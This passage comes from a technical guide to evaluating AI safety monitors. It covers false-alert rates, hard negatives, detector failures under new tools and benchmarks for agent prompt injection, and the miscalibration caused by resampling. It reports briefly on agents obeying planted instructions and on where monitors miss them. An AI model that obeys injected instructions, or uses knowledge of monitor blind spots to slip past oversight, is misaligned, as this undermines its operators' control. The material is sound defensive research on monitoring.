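| Recurrent network on the sequence of calls | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 94% | 23.8% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck, standard decision rule | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 79% | 7.3% | 0.4% |

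Even with an ROC-AUC of 0.879, one detector raises about 12 false alerts for every true one at a 2% attack rate, and about 250 at a 0.1% rate.

The researchers set the thresholds of the three trained detectors on the training data, where each detector caught 80% of the attacks. On the test sessions, the recurrent network caught only 68%. If the researchers had picked its threshold using the test sessions, they would not have seen this shortfall.

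### The make-up of the harmless cases

Precision also depends on which harmless cases are in the test. A hard negative is a harmless unit that resembles a failure, such as a pharmacist's question about lethal doses or an agent session with an unusual but legitimate payment. The logistic regression on behaviour and tools flagged 11.8% of AgentDrift's ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of its hard negatives. If h is the share of hard negatives among the harmless cases, then

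FPR = h × (FPR on hard negatives) + (1 − h) × (FPR on ordinary cases)

Hard negatives made up 27% of the harmless sessions in the test, which gives the FPR of 19.2% in the table. At a 2% attack rate, precision is 11.7% if none of the harmless sessions are hard negatives and 3.9% if all of them are. Changing the mix of harmless sessions can therefore change precision by a factor of three, about as much as a threefold change in the attack rate would.

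An operator who has both rates can calculate precision for their own mix of traffic. If 1% of harmless sessions were hard negatives, precision would be 11.5%, close to the best case. An operator who has only the combined rate of 19.2% cannot do this, because that rate reflects the mix that the benchmark's designers chose.

Leaving out hard negatives would be worse, because they show what a monitor responds to. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built a test in which every agent session contains a planted instruction. The agent obeys it in the harmful sessions and refuses it in the harmless ones. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an ROC-AUC of 0.99, while those that judged the content of the conversation reached 0.52, barely better than chance, probably because the planted text is present in both classes. If the harmless class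 had been ordinary sessions, the content-based monitors could have scored highly.

*SITO* tested a commercial text-safety service mostly on hard negatives, including genuine bank warnings, real job offers, and harmful messages that the test's generators had rewritten just enough to make them harmless. The service flagged 5.8% of the rewritten messages and 1.3% of legitimate messages on the same topics. It flagged none of the educational texts, accounts of past incidents or unrelated everyday messages. An overall FPR measured on such a collection probably overstates the FPR on ordinary traffic, though it could understate it on a platform where most people talk about money or dating.

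Recall also varies with the kind of failure. The service caught 95% of messages from perpetrators but only 64% of third-party reports of ongoing harm, which *SITO* counts as harmful because a moderator should see them. It caught 94% and 90% of the harmful texts by the two language models that wrote most of the test, but 68% of those by another model. That last figure rests on only 28 texts, but it suggests that recall may be higher on synthetic text than on what people write. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that recall at a 1% FPR was lower on harmful requests that the chatbot would answer than on those it would refuse.

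### When deployment brings new kinds of cases

Reweighting can correct for a different base rate, but not for cases that the test never contained. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding the names of some tools from detectors that had learned to rely on them, as would happen when an operator gives its agents new tools. Of the three trained detectors, the recurrent network ranked sessions best when all tools were known, and the logistic regression on behaviour alone ranked them worst. The order began to reverse when about half the tool calls involved unknown tools. With no known tools, the network's ROC-AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674, while the behavioural detector, which ignores tool names, stayed at 0.830.

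The FPR changed even more, rising from 4.5% to 73.7% for the network and from 19.2% to 65.7% for the logistic regression that used tools. The network had a special input for unknown tools, but no training session had used it, so its effect on the score was arbitrary. Replacing a fifth of the tool names in training with this input kept the FPR between 5% and 7%, although the ranking still got worse as tools became unfamiliar. An operator can check for this problem before launch by counting how many tool calls in its own traffic involve tools missing from the training data.

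The detectors did even worse on another benchmark. Those trained on AgentDrift ranked sessions from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of planted instructions, no better than chance, with ROC-AUCs from 0.47 to 0.52. At its original threshold, the logistic regression on behaviour and tools flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the compromised ones. The same types of detector reached ROC-AUCs from 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself, so the sessions did contain usable signals.

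The likely explanation is that the best detectors had learned how each benchmark was made. In AgentDrift, each category of session had its own template. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appeared in nearly all the attacks and in no harmless session, and searching for them gave an ROC-AUC of 0.998. Abbasi and colleagues therefore recommend running a simple word-based classifier on any benchmark, because if it gets a near-perfect score, a high score from a more sophisticated detector is weak evidence that the detector is good.

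AlignmentCheck was not trained on AgentDojo or AgentDrift. It ranked AgentDojo sessions well, with an ROC-AUC of 0.93, but its precision at a 2% attack rate was only 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model, precision was 32% on AgentDojo and 5.4% on AgentDrift. The difference comes from the false positive rate, which was 3.8% on AgentDojo and 31.3% on AgentDrift with the same model and instructions. The AgentDojo result may be optimistic because Meta had also evaluated the instructions on that benchmark. It is also imprecise, since AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless sessions, and the interval around the 32% runs from 20% to 59%.

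Traffic also keeps changing after launch, so even a test on an operator's own traffic goes out of date.

### What zero false flags can prove

*SITO* tested six categories of harm in English, with 115 to 118 harmless cases in each. The service flagged five of the harmless cases about social engineering (4.3%) and two each in bullying and money-mule recruitment (1.7%). At a base rate of 1%, between 18% and 36% of flags in these three categories would be correct, compared with 96% to 98% on the balanced test set.

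These counts are so small that one more false flag in money-mule recruitment would lower its precision from 36% to 27%. The service also gave a different decision on 3.2% of all cases when *SITO* sent them again, so repeating the test could easily add or remove a false flag. ImproveIT Solutions paid for the study on behalf of the service's vendor, which corrected factual errors in the manuscript but, according to *SITO*, had no editorial control.

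In the other three categories, the service raised no false flags. If its true FPR there were zero, its precision would be 100% at any base rate. But a monitor with an FPR of 1% would also have about a 31% chance of raising no false flags on 117 harmless cases. *SITO* gives an upper limit of 3.2% for the FPR in these categories. At that limit and a base rate of 1%, only about one flag in five would be correct.

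A simple rule gives a similar limit. If the true FPR is f and the cases are independent, the chance of no false flags among n harmless cases is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that is still compatible with the result, in the sense that this chance is at least 5%, satisfies

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3 / n

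This is the rule of three, which gives 2.5% to 2.6% for 115 to 118 cases. *SITO*'s 3.2% is a little higher because it comes from a two-sided 95% Wilson interval, whose upper limit is 3.84 / (n + 3.84) when there are no false flags.

The same rule gives the number of harmless cases a test needs. Showing that the FPR is below 1% takes 300 harmless cases with no false flags, showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000. A single false flag raises that last number to about 47,000. A test this large is reasonable for a monitor of very rare harms, because at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a recall of 80%, even an FPR of 0.01% gives a precision of only 44%.

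A monitor whose true FPR is exactly 0.01% would pass the 30,000-case test only 5% of the time. To have a good chance of passing, a monitor needs an FPR well below that limit. With an FPR of 0.001%, it would pass about 74% of the time.

GPT-5.4's perfect precision in *PreAct-Bench* calls for the same caution. The benchmark has at most 1,000 harmless sequences, so even with no false positives, the upper limit on the FPR is at least 0.3% by the rule of three. At an FPR of 0.3%, precision would be about 95% if the base rate were 8%, but about 19% if it were 1 in 1,000.

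The 30,000 cases have to be independent, because 30,000 variations on a hundred messages would provide little more information than the hundred messages alone. *SITO* notes that its intervals may be too narrow, because it built some harmless cases from harmful ones and generated others in batches of five.

To measure the FPR, the operator can run the monitor on 30,000 random conversations from ordinary traffic and have people review only the flagged ones. The FPR is the number of wrong flags divided by the number of harmless conversations. The operator can count every unflagged conversation as harmless, because when failures are rare, the few that the monitor may miss barely change the denominator. Recall needs a separate set of known failures, because this sample contains too few.

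This also produces a better mix of harmless cases than most benchmarks have. In *SITO*, the messages most like everyday traffic were the smallest group. The service flagged none of them, but there were only 99, so by the rule of three its FPR on them could be as high as 3%.

### The dispute over ROC-AUC and PR-AUC

When failures are rare, researchers often prefer PR-AUC to ROC-AUC. They usually cite Davis and Goadrich (2006) and Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), whose title states that the precision-recall plot is more informative on imbalanced data sets. Abbasi and colleagues cite both for the point that an ROC curve does not change with the base rate and so can hide many false alerts. Siblini and colleagues argue that ROC-AUC gives false positives too little importance. ROC-AUC compares them with the huge number of harmless cases, whereas precision compares them with the number of correct flags,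 which is closer to what a reviewer experiences.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general preference. They show that the two areas can be written in nearly the same form:

ROC-AUC = 1 − average of f(t)

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − b) × average of f(t) / q(t)

Both averages are over the scores t of the failures. Here f(t) is the FPR and q(t) is the flag rate when the threshold is t. For a fixed data set, the division by q(t) is the only difference that depends on the monitor. The flag rate is small at high thresholds, so PR-AUC gives extra weight to mistakes among the highest scores.

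PR-AUC gives more weight than ROC-AUC to the top of a monitor's ranking. Suppose a monitor ranks 100 conversations, two of which are failures, and puts the failures in places 2 and 51. The ROC-AUC is 0.745 and the PR-AUC is 0.27. Moving the first failure from place 2 to place 1 raises the ROC-AUC to 0.750 and the PR-AUC to 0.52. Moving the second from place 51 to place 50 instead also raises the ROC-AUC to 0.750, but leaves the PR-AUC at 0.27.

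The better behaviour depends on how the operator will use the scores. If reviewers can read only the top few conversations, the improvement at the top matters far more, and PR-AUC weights it accordingly. If missing a failure would be very harmful and the operator intends to set a low threshold, the lower part of the ranking matters, and PR-AUC gives it almost no weight. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the measures should depend on the intended use, not on imbalance alone.

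PR-AUC can also favour groups with a higher base rate. In the same paper's simulation, 5% of cases were positive in one group and 1% in the other. Repeatedly choosing the version of a model with the best overall PR-AUC improved the ranking mainly in the first group, and made it worse in the second group in the more realistic of two set-ups. Choosing by ROC-AUC improved the ranking in both groups. On four real data sets, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates and agreed with the theory where the rates differed more. If an operator's failures are concentrated in one language or product, choosing a monitor by PR-AUC could improve it mainly for that language or product.

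Neither ROC-AUC nor PR-AUC describes a monitor's performance at the one threshold an operator will use. ROC-AUC also doesn't show how many flags will be false, but that doesn't make PR-AUC the better way to choose a monitor. In the tests by Abbasi and colleagues, AlignmentCheck's graded scores had a PR-AUC of 0.089 at a 2% attack rate, against 0.232 for the logistic regression on behaviour and tools. Yet at thresholds meant to catch 80% of attacks, both caught 77%, with a precision of 8.3% for AlignmentCheck and 7.6% for the regression. In *SITO*'s gambling category, the service's risk score had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.000, but its recommended actions missed 14% of the harmful cases.

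### What to report

Recall at a fixed low false positive rate (FPR) is the most useful single figure for comparing monitors. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) explain in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* why the FPR must be the same for every monitor. Any monitor catches more harmful outputs if it flags more, so comparing monitors at their own thresholds confuses how well they rank cases with how readily they flag them.

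A test should fix the false positive rate (FPR) at a level the operator could tolerate in deployment. Pramod and colleagues avoided F1 because it depends on the share of harmful cases, and instead reported recall at an FPR below 10%. That works for comparing monitors on a benchmark, but if 1 case in 1,000 is harmful, an FPR of 10% limits precision to about 1% even with perfect recall. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real users, and the resulting 100 flags are enough for a fairly stable threshold. At an FPR of 0.01%, the same prompts would produce only one flag, which is too few to set the threshold reliably.

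Users who try to avoid detection lower recall, so a test without them overstates it.

Results should also include confidence intervals, the number of cases of each kind, and precision at several plausible base rates. The example below is for a monitor whose operator fixed the threshold before the test. The ranges are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Test cases | Number | Flagged | Rate and range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
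| Known failures | 500 | 400 | Recall 80% (76% to 83%) |
| Harmless conversations from random traffic | 30,000 | 12 | FPR 0.04% (0.02% to 0.07%) |
| Hard negatives | 500 | 40 | FPR 8% (6% to 11%) |

The random traffic already contains hard negatives in their natural proportion, so its FPR is the right one for calculating precision. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, precision would be 67%, and combining the least and most favourable ends of the ranges gives 52% to 78%. At 1 in 10,000, it would be 17% (10% to 27%). The separate figure for hard negatives matters when traffic contains more of them. If they made up an additional 1% of harmless conversations, the FPR would triple to about 0.12%, and precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would fall from 67% to 40%.

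## How resampling the training data changes a monitor's probabilities

Developers who have very few failures to train a monitor on often resample the training data by dropping, repeating or generating examples until failures make up half of the data or some other large share. The monitor's scores are then usually far too high to read as probabilities, and averaging them overestimates the failure rate. Only trained classifiers have this problem. An LLM judge has no training set to resample, although its scores can be miscalibrated for other reasons.

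### Why builders resample

Suppose, with the same rates as in the earlier precision example, that 1 conversation in 1,000 is a failure and a monitor's only clue is a signal that appears in 80% of failures and 1% of harmless conversations. A classifier trained on 100,000 such conversations correctly learns that a conversation has a 7.4% probability of being a failure if it contains the signal and a 0.02% probability if it doesn't. If the classifier flags at a score of 0.5, a common default, it flags nothing because both probabilities are below that threshold.

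The odds of a failure start at 1 to 999, so the signal would have to be 999 times as common in failures as in harmless conversations for the score to reach 0.5. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in simulated medical data where 1% of patients had the condition. With logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, the median recall was 0% at a threshold of 0.5.

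If the builder trains on equal numbers of failures and harmless conversations instead, the score for the signal rises to 98.8%, and the classifier flags every conversation that contains it. Lowering the first classifier's threshold to 1% would have flagged the same conversations. Builders have other reasons to resample. Dropping harmless examples makes training faster, and a learning algorithm that minimises total errors may learn to detect failures poorly because they account for so few of the errors.

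### Undersampling, oversampling and class weights

The 100,000 training conversations include 100 failures and 99,900 harmless conversations. In random undersampling, the builder keeps all the failures and draws 100 harmless conversations at random. The classes are now equal, but only 200 examples remain.

In random oversampling, the builder keeps all the harmless conversations and draws from the failures with replacement until there are 99,900 failures. Each original failure then appears about 999 times. The copies contain no new information, and a flexible model can fit them too closely. *SMOTE* (Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues, 2011; first published in 2002) illustrates this with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. On mammography data, the copying led to a tree with a small region around each copied case.

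Class weights leave the data unchanged and multiply each failure's contribution to the training loss, the total error that training is meant to minimise. *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* (Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet, 2024) gives the default weight as the number of harmless examples divided by the number of failures, which is 999 here. In a model that minimises a sum of losses, one example with a weight of 999 counts as much as 999 copies, so class weights and oversampling should shift the probabilities equally.

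Some methods choose which harmless examples to drop. NearMiss, which Sakho and colleagues also describe, measures how far each harmless example is from its nearest failures and drops the closest ones first. In a monitor's training data, this would remove many of the hard negatives.

### SMOTE

The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE) adds invented failures instead of copies. It needs each example as a list of numbers, so that distances between examples have a meaning. To invent one failure, the algorithm follows these steps:

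1. Pick a failure, x.
2. Find its k nearest neighbours among the other failures. Usually k is 5.
3. Pick one of these neighbours, x′, at random.
4. Draw a random number w between 0 and 1.
5. Create a new failure at z = x + w × (x′ − x).

Chawla and colleagues give an example with two features. The failure is at (6, 4) and its neighbour is at (4, 3), so the difference is (−2, −1). If w is 0.3, the new failure is at (6 − 0.6, 4 − 0.3), or (5.4, 3.7). Other values of w give other points on the straight line between the two originals.

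Their pseudo-code differs slightly from this description because it draws a new random number for each feature. With 0.5 for the first feature and 0.1 for the second, the new point would be (5, 3.9), which is off the line. New points could then fall anywhere in the rectangle with the two originals at opposite corners. Later papers use a single random number for each new point.

Balancing 100 failures against 99,900 harmless conversations with SMOTE alone would take 998 synthetic failures for each real one. Joining each failure to five neighbours gives at most 500 lines, so each line would hold about 200 synthetic points on average. Chawla and colleagues created at most five synthetic examples for each original and also undersampled the common class.

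*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) breaks SMOTE into six choices, including which failures to start from, which neighbours to use and where to put the new point on the line between a failure and its neighbour. The original method uses the simplest option for each choice, and the 37 variants surveyed change one or more of them. For example, Borderline SMOTE starts only from failures whose neighbours are mostly, but not entirely, harmless.

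A monitor that reads text usually works from an embedding, a list of several hundred or more values that a language model computes from the text. A point halfway between two embeddings may not correspond to any text a chatbot could write. Chawla and colleagues designed SMOTE for continuous features, and Sakho and colleagues did not include text in their study.

### Training, calibration, test and audit data

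The training set is one of four data sets that someone might resample. A calibration set is a separate collection of labelled examples used to convert scores into probabilities. An audit sample is a set of units that the operator draws from deployment by a known random rule and has carefully labelled.

| Data set | Purpose | Effect of making half of it failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training set | Fitting the monitor | Raises the scores, and so also recall and FPR at a fixed threshold |
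| Calibration set | Turning scores into probabilities | Raises the probabilities, even if the training data had the natural mix |
| Test set | Measuring performance | Raises precision, F1 and PR-AUC but not recall or FPR |
| Audit sample | Estimating the failure rate | Raises the estimate unless each unit has the right weight |

Calibrating a monitor on a balanced set can make its correct probabilities wrong. The classifier trained on the natural mix correctly gives a conversation with the signal a score of 7.4%. In a balanced calibration set, 98.8% of the examples with that score are failures, so calibration raises the score to 98.8%.

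Resampling the test set doesn't change the monitor, and Bayes' rule can convert the results to a realistic base rate. This conversion is unreliable if the builder runs SMOTE before splitting the data into training and test sets. Some synthetic failures then lie between a training example and a test example, so the test set contains near copies of the training data, and the measured recall will usually be too high. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample of 300 applications of SMOTE that 37% resample the whole data set before splitting it.

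An operator uses an audit sample to measure the class mix. If a monitor has 7.4% precision and reviewers read 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations, they will find about 37 failures, or 3.7% of the sample, although the true rate is 0.1%. To estimate the true rate, the operator has to weight the results from each group by its share of the traffic.

### How far the scores shift

The size of the shift follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. With a true base rate b and a likelihood ratio L, here for a conversation's features instead of a flag,

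true odds of failure = b / (1 − b) × L

Random resampling changes how many failures and harmless conversations there are, but on average it does not change what either group looks like, so L stays the same. If failures make up a share t of the training data, an accurate model learns

model odds = t / (1 − t) × L

Dividing the first equation by the second removes L:

true odds = model odds × [b / (1 − b)] / [t / (1 − t)]

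A score of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. If half the training data were failures, the training odds of failure were 1 to 1. At a true base rate of 1 in 1,000, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/999, or 1 to 111, which is a probability of about 0.9%.

The next table converts other scores from a model trained on balanced classes.

| Score | True probability at 1 in 100 | At 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 |
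| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 8.3% | 0.9% | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

The correction multiplies all the odds by the same number, so it does not change the order of the scores. A user who looks only at ROC-AUC or PR-AUC will therefore not notice that the probabilities have shifted. Resampling itself can change the ranking, because undersampling leaves the model fewer examples to learn from and oversampling can make it fit the copied examples too closely.

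The correction adds a constant to the log-odds. For balanced training data and a base rate of 1%, the constant is −ln 99, or about −4.6. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the correction needed with the calibration intercept, the amount one has to add to a model's log-odds to make its probabilities right on average. They ran 24 simulated scenarios 2,000 times each, and the calibration intercepts of their logistic regressions were close to the predicted values after undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE.

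| Share of patients with the condition | Predicted intercept | Median intercepts after resampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
| 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| 30% | −0.8 | −0.7 or lower |

Without resampling, the median intercepts were between −0.05 and 0.03. Resampling also shifted the intercepts in data from real patients with ovarian tumours. Because 19% of the training cases were malignant, the expected intercept was −1.4, and the resampled models had intercepts from −1.32 to −1.50.

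### From shifted scores to a false failure rate

If a monitor's probabilities are right, their average over all conversations equals the failure rate. But if the monitor was trained on balanced classes, averaging its scores can give a very inaccurate estimate of that rate.

With the same single signal and 100 failures among 100,000 conversations, the balanced model assigns a failure probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.01), or 98.77%, to conversations with the signal. It assigns 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.99), or 16.81%, to those without it.

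| | With the signal | Without the signal | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |
| Real failures | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Balanced model's probability | 98.77% | 16.81% | |
| Expected failures by that model | 1,066 | 16,625 | 17,691 |
| Corrected probability | 7.41% | 0.02% | |
| Expected failures after correction | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The balanced model's probabilities average 17,691 / 100,000, or 17.7%, which is 177 times the true failure rate. Dividing the odds by 999 corrects the probabilities. With the signal, the odds fall from 80 to 80/999, a probability of 7.41%. Without it, they fall from 0.202 to 0.0002, a probability of 0.02%. The average is then 0.1%, which matches the true failure rate.

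Most of the error in the estimate comes from the nearly 99,000 conversations without the signal. The model gives each of them a score of only 0.17, which is too low to flag, so checking the flagged conversations would not reveal most of the error.

Milder resampling produces a smaller error. The average score would be 3.1% if failures made up 10% of the training data, and 0.68% if they made up 1%. A better monitor also reduces the error, since one that separates the classes perfectly gives scores of 0 and 1 whatever the training mix. But even with a signal that appeared in 99.9% of failures and 0.01% of harmless conversations, training on balanced classes would give an average of 0.21%, twice the true rate.

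Some estimates of the failure rate avoid distortion from resampled training data because they don't use the monitor's scores as probabilities. An operator can label a properly weighted audit sample, or count flags and correct the count with the monitor's measured recall and FPR. Resampling may have changed the recall and FPR, but the operator measures both on the finished monitor, so the measurements include any change.

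### Correcting the odds

The simplest repair is to apply the odds shift to every score. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, writes it for probabilities instead of odds:

corrected p = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × s), with r = b / t and s = (1 − b) / (1 − t)

If a monitor trained on balanced data gives a score of 0.90 and the base rate is 1 in 1,000, r is 0.002 and s is 1.998, so the corrected probability is again 0.9%. Liu cites Elkan (2001) and Saerens and colleagues (2002) for the formula, and credits Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2015) with showing how undersampling shifts probabilities and how to correct for it.

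A builder who kept all the failures but undersampled the harmless examples can also correct the model's odds of failure by multiplying them by the fraction of harmless examples kept. If the builder kept one in 999, the multiplier is 1/999. This adjusts the odds to the class mix of the original data, which may differ from the mix in deployment because training sets for monitors often include failures that testers provoked on purpose. The base rate in the formula therefore has to be the one in deployment.

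The correction is circular as a way of measuring the failure rate, because the operator has to know the base rate to apply it. If the operator in the example assumed a base rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, the corrected probabilities would average 0.68%, and most of that figure would come from the assumption. The odds shift can make individual scores usable, but the operator still needs an audit sample to supply the base rate first.

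The formula also requires each class in the training data to have the same make-up as in deployment. Random undersampling and oversampling preserve that make-up, apart from chance variation, but NearMiss and the common practice of filling the training set with hard negatives do not. Suppose the signal appears in 10% of the harmless training examples because the builder selected difficult ones, but in only 1% of harmless conversations in deployment. The model learns a likelihood ratio of 8 instead of 80. After the usual odds shift to correct for the class mix, the average probability is 0.03%, less than a third of the true failure rate.

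Finally, the model has to be accurate for the mix it was trained on. Logistic regression roughly meets this condition with enough data, but some flexible models don't. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, can put a failure and its copies into a region of their own. The copies then have little effect on the probabilities elsewhere, so the shift is smaller than the formula predicts. Applying the full correction then makes the scores too low.

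### Why the correction is not exact for SMOTE

The synthetic failures that SMOTE generates differ systematically from real ones. In *A Novel Distribution Analysis for SMOTE oversampling method in Handling Class Imbalance*, Elreedy and Atiya (2019) applied SMOTE to small samples from three large data sets and compared the synthetic points with the full data. The synthetic points had nearly the right averages but were too close together. Their total variance was about 11% too low with three features, and 23% to 28% too low with all features (14 to 28, depending on the data set).

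A short calculation shows why the spread shrinks. Suppose x and x′ were two independent draws from the same class, each with variance V. The variance of a point between them would be

V × average of [(1 − w)² + w²] = V × (1/3 + 1/3) = 2V/3

Interpolating between random pairs would therefore lose a third of the variance. SMOTE loses less because it pairs each example with a near neighbour. The loss grows when the neighbours are further away, which happens with more features, fewer examples or a larger k. Elreedy and Atiya found that all three changes made the synthetic points less faithful.

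Elreedy, Atiya and Kamalov (2023), in *A theoretical distribution analysis of synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE)*, derived an exact formula for the distribution of the synthetic points. They fix one example and the distance to its neighbour, spread the neighbour's probability along the line between them, and average over all distances and starting examples. The distribution of the synthetic points generally differs from that of the real class.

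Sakho and colleagues add that SMOTE can't create points outside the region that the real examples enclose and creates too few points near the edge of the class. If the failures formed three tight groups at the corners of a triangle and SMOTE connected them, the synthetic points would lie near the sides, with none in the middle.

This matters for monitors because some kinds of failure will be very rare. If a training set has only three failures of one kind, each has two neighbours of its own kind, so at least three of its five nearest neighbours must be of another kind. At least 60% of the synthetic points that start from these three failures will therefore lie between two unrelated kinds of harm, in a region that harmless conversations may occupy. Suppose this region contains 1% of harmless conversations, 2% of SMOTE's synthetic failures and no real failures. A model trained on the balanced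 data learns a 67% probability of failure there. The odds shift reduces this to 0.2%, which is still twice the base rate, although the true probability is zero.

Sakho and colleagues prove that if k stays at 5 while the number of real examples grows, the distribution of the synthetic points approaches that of the real class. Kamalov, Sulieman and Pedrycz (2026) also prove a convergence result in *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples*. In *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling*, Ahmad, Mousavi Kalan and colleagues (2025) derive a bound on how far a classifier's average loss on synthetic examples can be from its average loss on the real class.

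These results offer limited reassurance because, in the analysis by Sakho and colleagues, the synthetic points become faithful by crowding around the originals. SMOTE then amounts to random oversampling with more computation. Convergence can also be slow, since the typical distance between a synthetic point and its original is on the order of (k/n)^(1/d), where n is the number of real examples and d the number of features. With two features, going from 100 to 10,000 failures cuts this quantity from 0.22 to 0.02. With ten features, it falls only from 0.74 to 0.47. Embeddings have far more dimensions, although real texts probably vary along fewer of them. A builder with 100 failures should expect SMOTE to distort the class.

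Liu tested how well the odds shift corrects for SMOTE on five public data sets, using gradient boosting, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence. Liu measured expected calibration error (ECE), which is calculated by sorting the predictions into bins, finding the gap between the average prediction and the actual share of positive cases in each bin, and averaging those gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The ECE was 0.090 after SMOTE alone and 0.096 with the odds shift added, so the correction did not help.

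Liu's explanation, which he calls a hypothesis, is that SMOTE changes the make-up of the rare class. The experiment does not include the same correction on undersampled data for comparison. The results also fit another explanation, that SMOTE had barely shifted these models' probabilities. On a data set about adults' incomes, undersampling raised the ECE from 0.022 to 0.123, averaged over gradient boosting and random forests, while SMOTE raised it only to 0.024. Correcting for a full shift that had not happened would make the probabilities too low. On this data set, the correction raised the ECE of the gradient boosting model from 0.035 to 0.082.

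The income data may be especially unsuited to SMOTE. Liu converted categories such as occupation into columns of zeros and ones, and interpolating between two people with different occupations gives fractions that no real person has. A decision tree can use those fractions to separate the invented cases from the real ones, and the invented cases then hardly affect the scores of real people. Logistic regression can't isolate points like this, and in the logistic regressions by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, SMOTE shifted the average almost exactly as the formula predicts. An operator therefore can't tell from the resampling method alone how large the correction should be.

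### Recalibrating on the natural class mix

Measuring the shift on labelled data with the natural class mix is a more dependable way to correct the probabilities than using the formula. It doesn't require knowing how the builder resampled the training data or whether the formula's conditions hold.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues used the simplest correction, which adds one constant to the log-odds of every prediction. They fitted the constant on the original, unbalanced training data. This brought the median calibration intercepts to between −0.07 and 0.03, even after SMOTE. The only exception was a set of models with 24 features that undersampling had left with about 25 cases of each class, too few to fit an ordinary logistic regression.

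One constant corrects the average but not the spread. After SMOTE, and to a lesser extent after random oversampling, the probabilities were also too extreme, with high ones too high and low ones too low. Platt scaling deals with this by fitting a second number that stretches or compresses the scores:

corrected log-odds = a + c × score

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any step function that never decreases as the score rises. This lets it follow an irregular pattern of errors, but it needs more data. It can also give the same probability to cases that had different scores, which loses some of the ranking.

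Liu recalibrated models trained with SMOTE, using Platt scaling and isotonic regression and holding back 30% of the training data for calibration. Averaged over the five data sets and both types of model, the ECE fell from 0.061 to 0.021 with Platt scaling and to 0.025 with isotonic regression. It was 0.052 without resampling or recalibration. With flexible models, the calibration data has to be separate from the training data, because a model may have memorised its training examples and would look better calibrated on them than it is on new data.

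A low ECE is weak evidence of good calibration when failures are rare, because ECE counts absolute differences. A monitor that gave every conversation a probability of 1% when the true rate was 0.1% would have an ECE of only 0.009. Liu found that SMOTE increased ECE by the same amount on average and described the increase as small, but it could mean a tenfold error in an estimated failure rate. It is more informative to compare the average probability with the observed share of failures, both overall and among the highest scores.

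The main difficulty is finding enough failures. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a calibration set of 30,000 random conversations contains about 30 failures. Chance alone makes that count uncertain by about 36% in either direction, and the corrected average is at least as uncertain. Thirty failures are enough to fit one constant, but isotonic regression would have very little data at the high scores. The operator can find more failures by labeling more of the high-scoring conversations, provided that the fit uses weights to restore the natural mix.

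Once the probabilities are right, a threshold of 0.5 flags almost nothing, as it did before resampling. In the example, the score for the signal returns to 7.4%. Liu's recalibrated models accordingly had slightly lower F1 scores at that threshold than the models trained with SMOTE alone. An operator who corrects the probabilities also has to lower the threshold.

Recalibrated probabilities are also correct only for the base rate in the calibration data. If the failure rate in the example doubled to 0.2%, the share of conversations with the signal would rise from 1.08% to 1.16%, and the average recalibrated probability would rise from 0.100% to 0.106%, an increase of only 6%. To detect such a change, the operator needs newly labelled conversations or a method that does not rely on the old probabilities still being correct.

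## Whether to resample at all

Resampling makes a monitor's probabilities wrong, and correcting them takes labelled data. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues argue that resampling is worthwhile only if the resampled model ranks cases better than a model trained on the original data. If resampling just makes the monitor flag more outputs, lowering the original model's threshold does the same without requiring that correction.

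### Logistic regression

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tested this on the records of 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. Their models predicted malignancy from each woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths on it. They trained the models on four-fifths of the data, either unchanged or balanced by undersampling, oversampling or SMOTE, and tested them on the other 674 women.

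At a threshold of 0.5, the models trained on the original data caught about 30% of the malignant tumours, with a specificity of 96%. The resampled models caught between 69% and 75%, with a specificity of 74% to 78%. But the original models did equally well once the researchers lowered the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. The ROC-AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every version of the training data, so resampling had not improved the models' ranking of tumours.

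Their simulations gave the same result. The training sets had 2,500 or 5,000 cases, 3 to 24 predictors and an outcome rate of 30%, 10% or 1%. Resampling never raised the median ROC-AUC. Undersampling often lowered the ROC-AUC, especially at an outcome rate of 1%, where it left very few cases to learn from.

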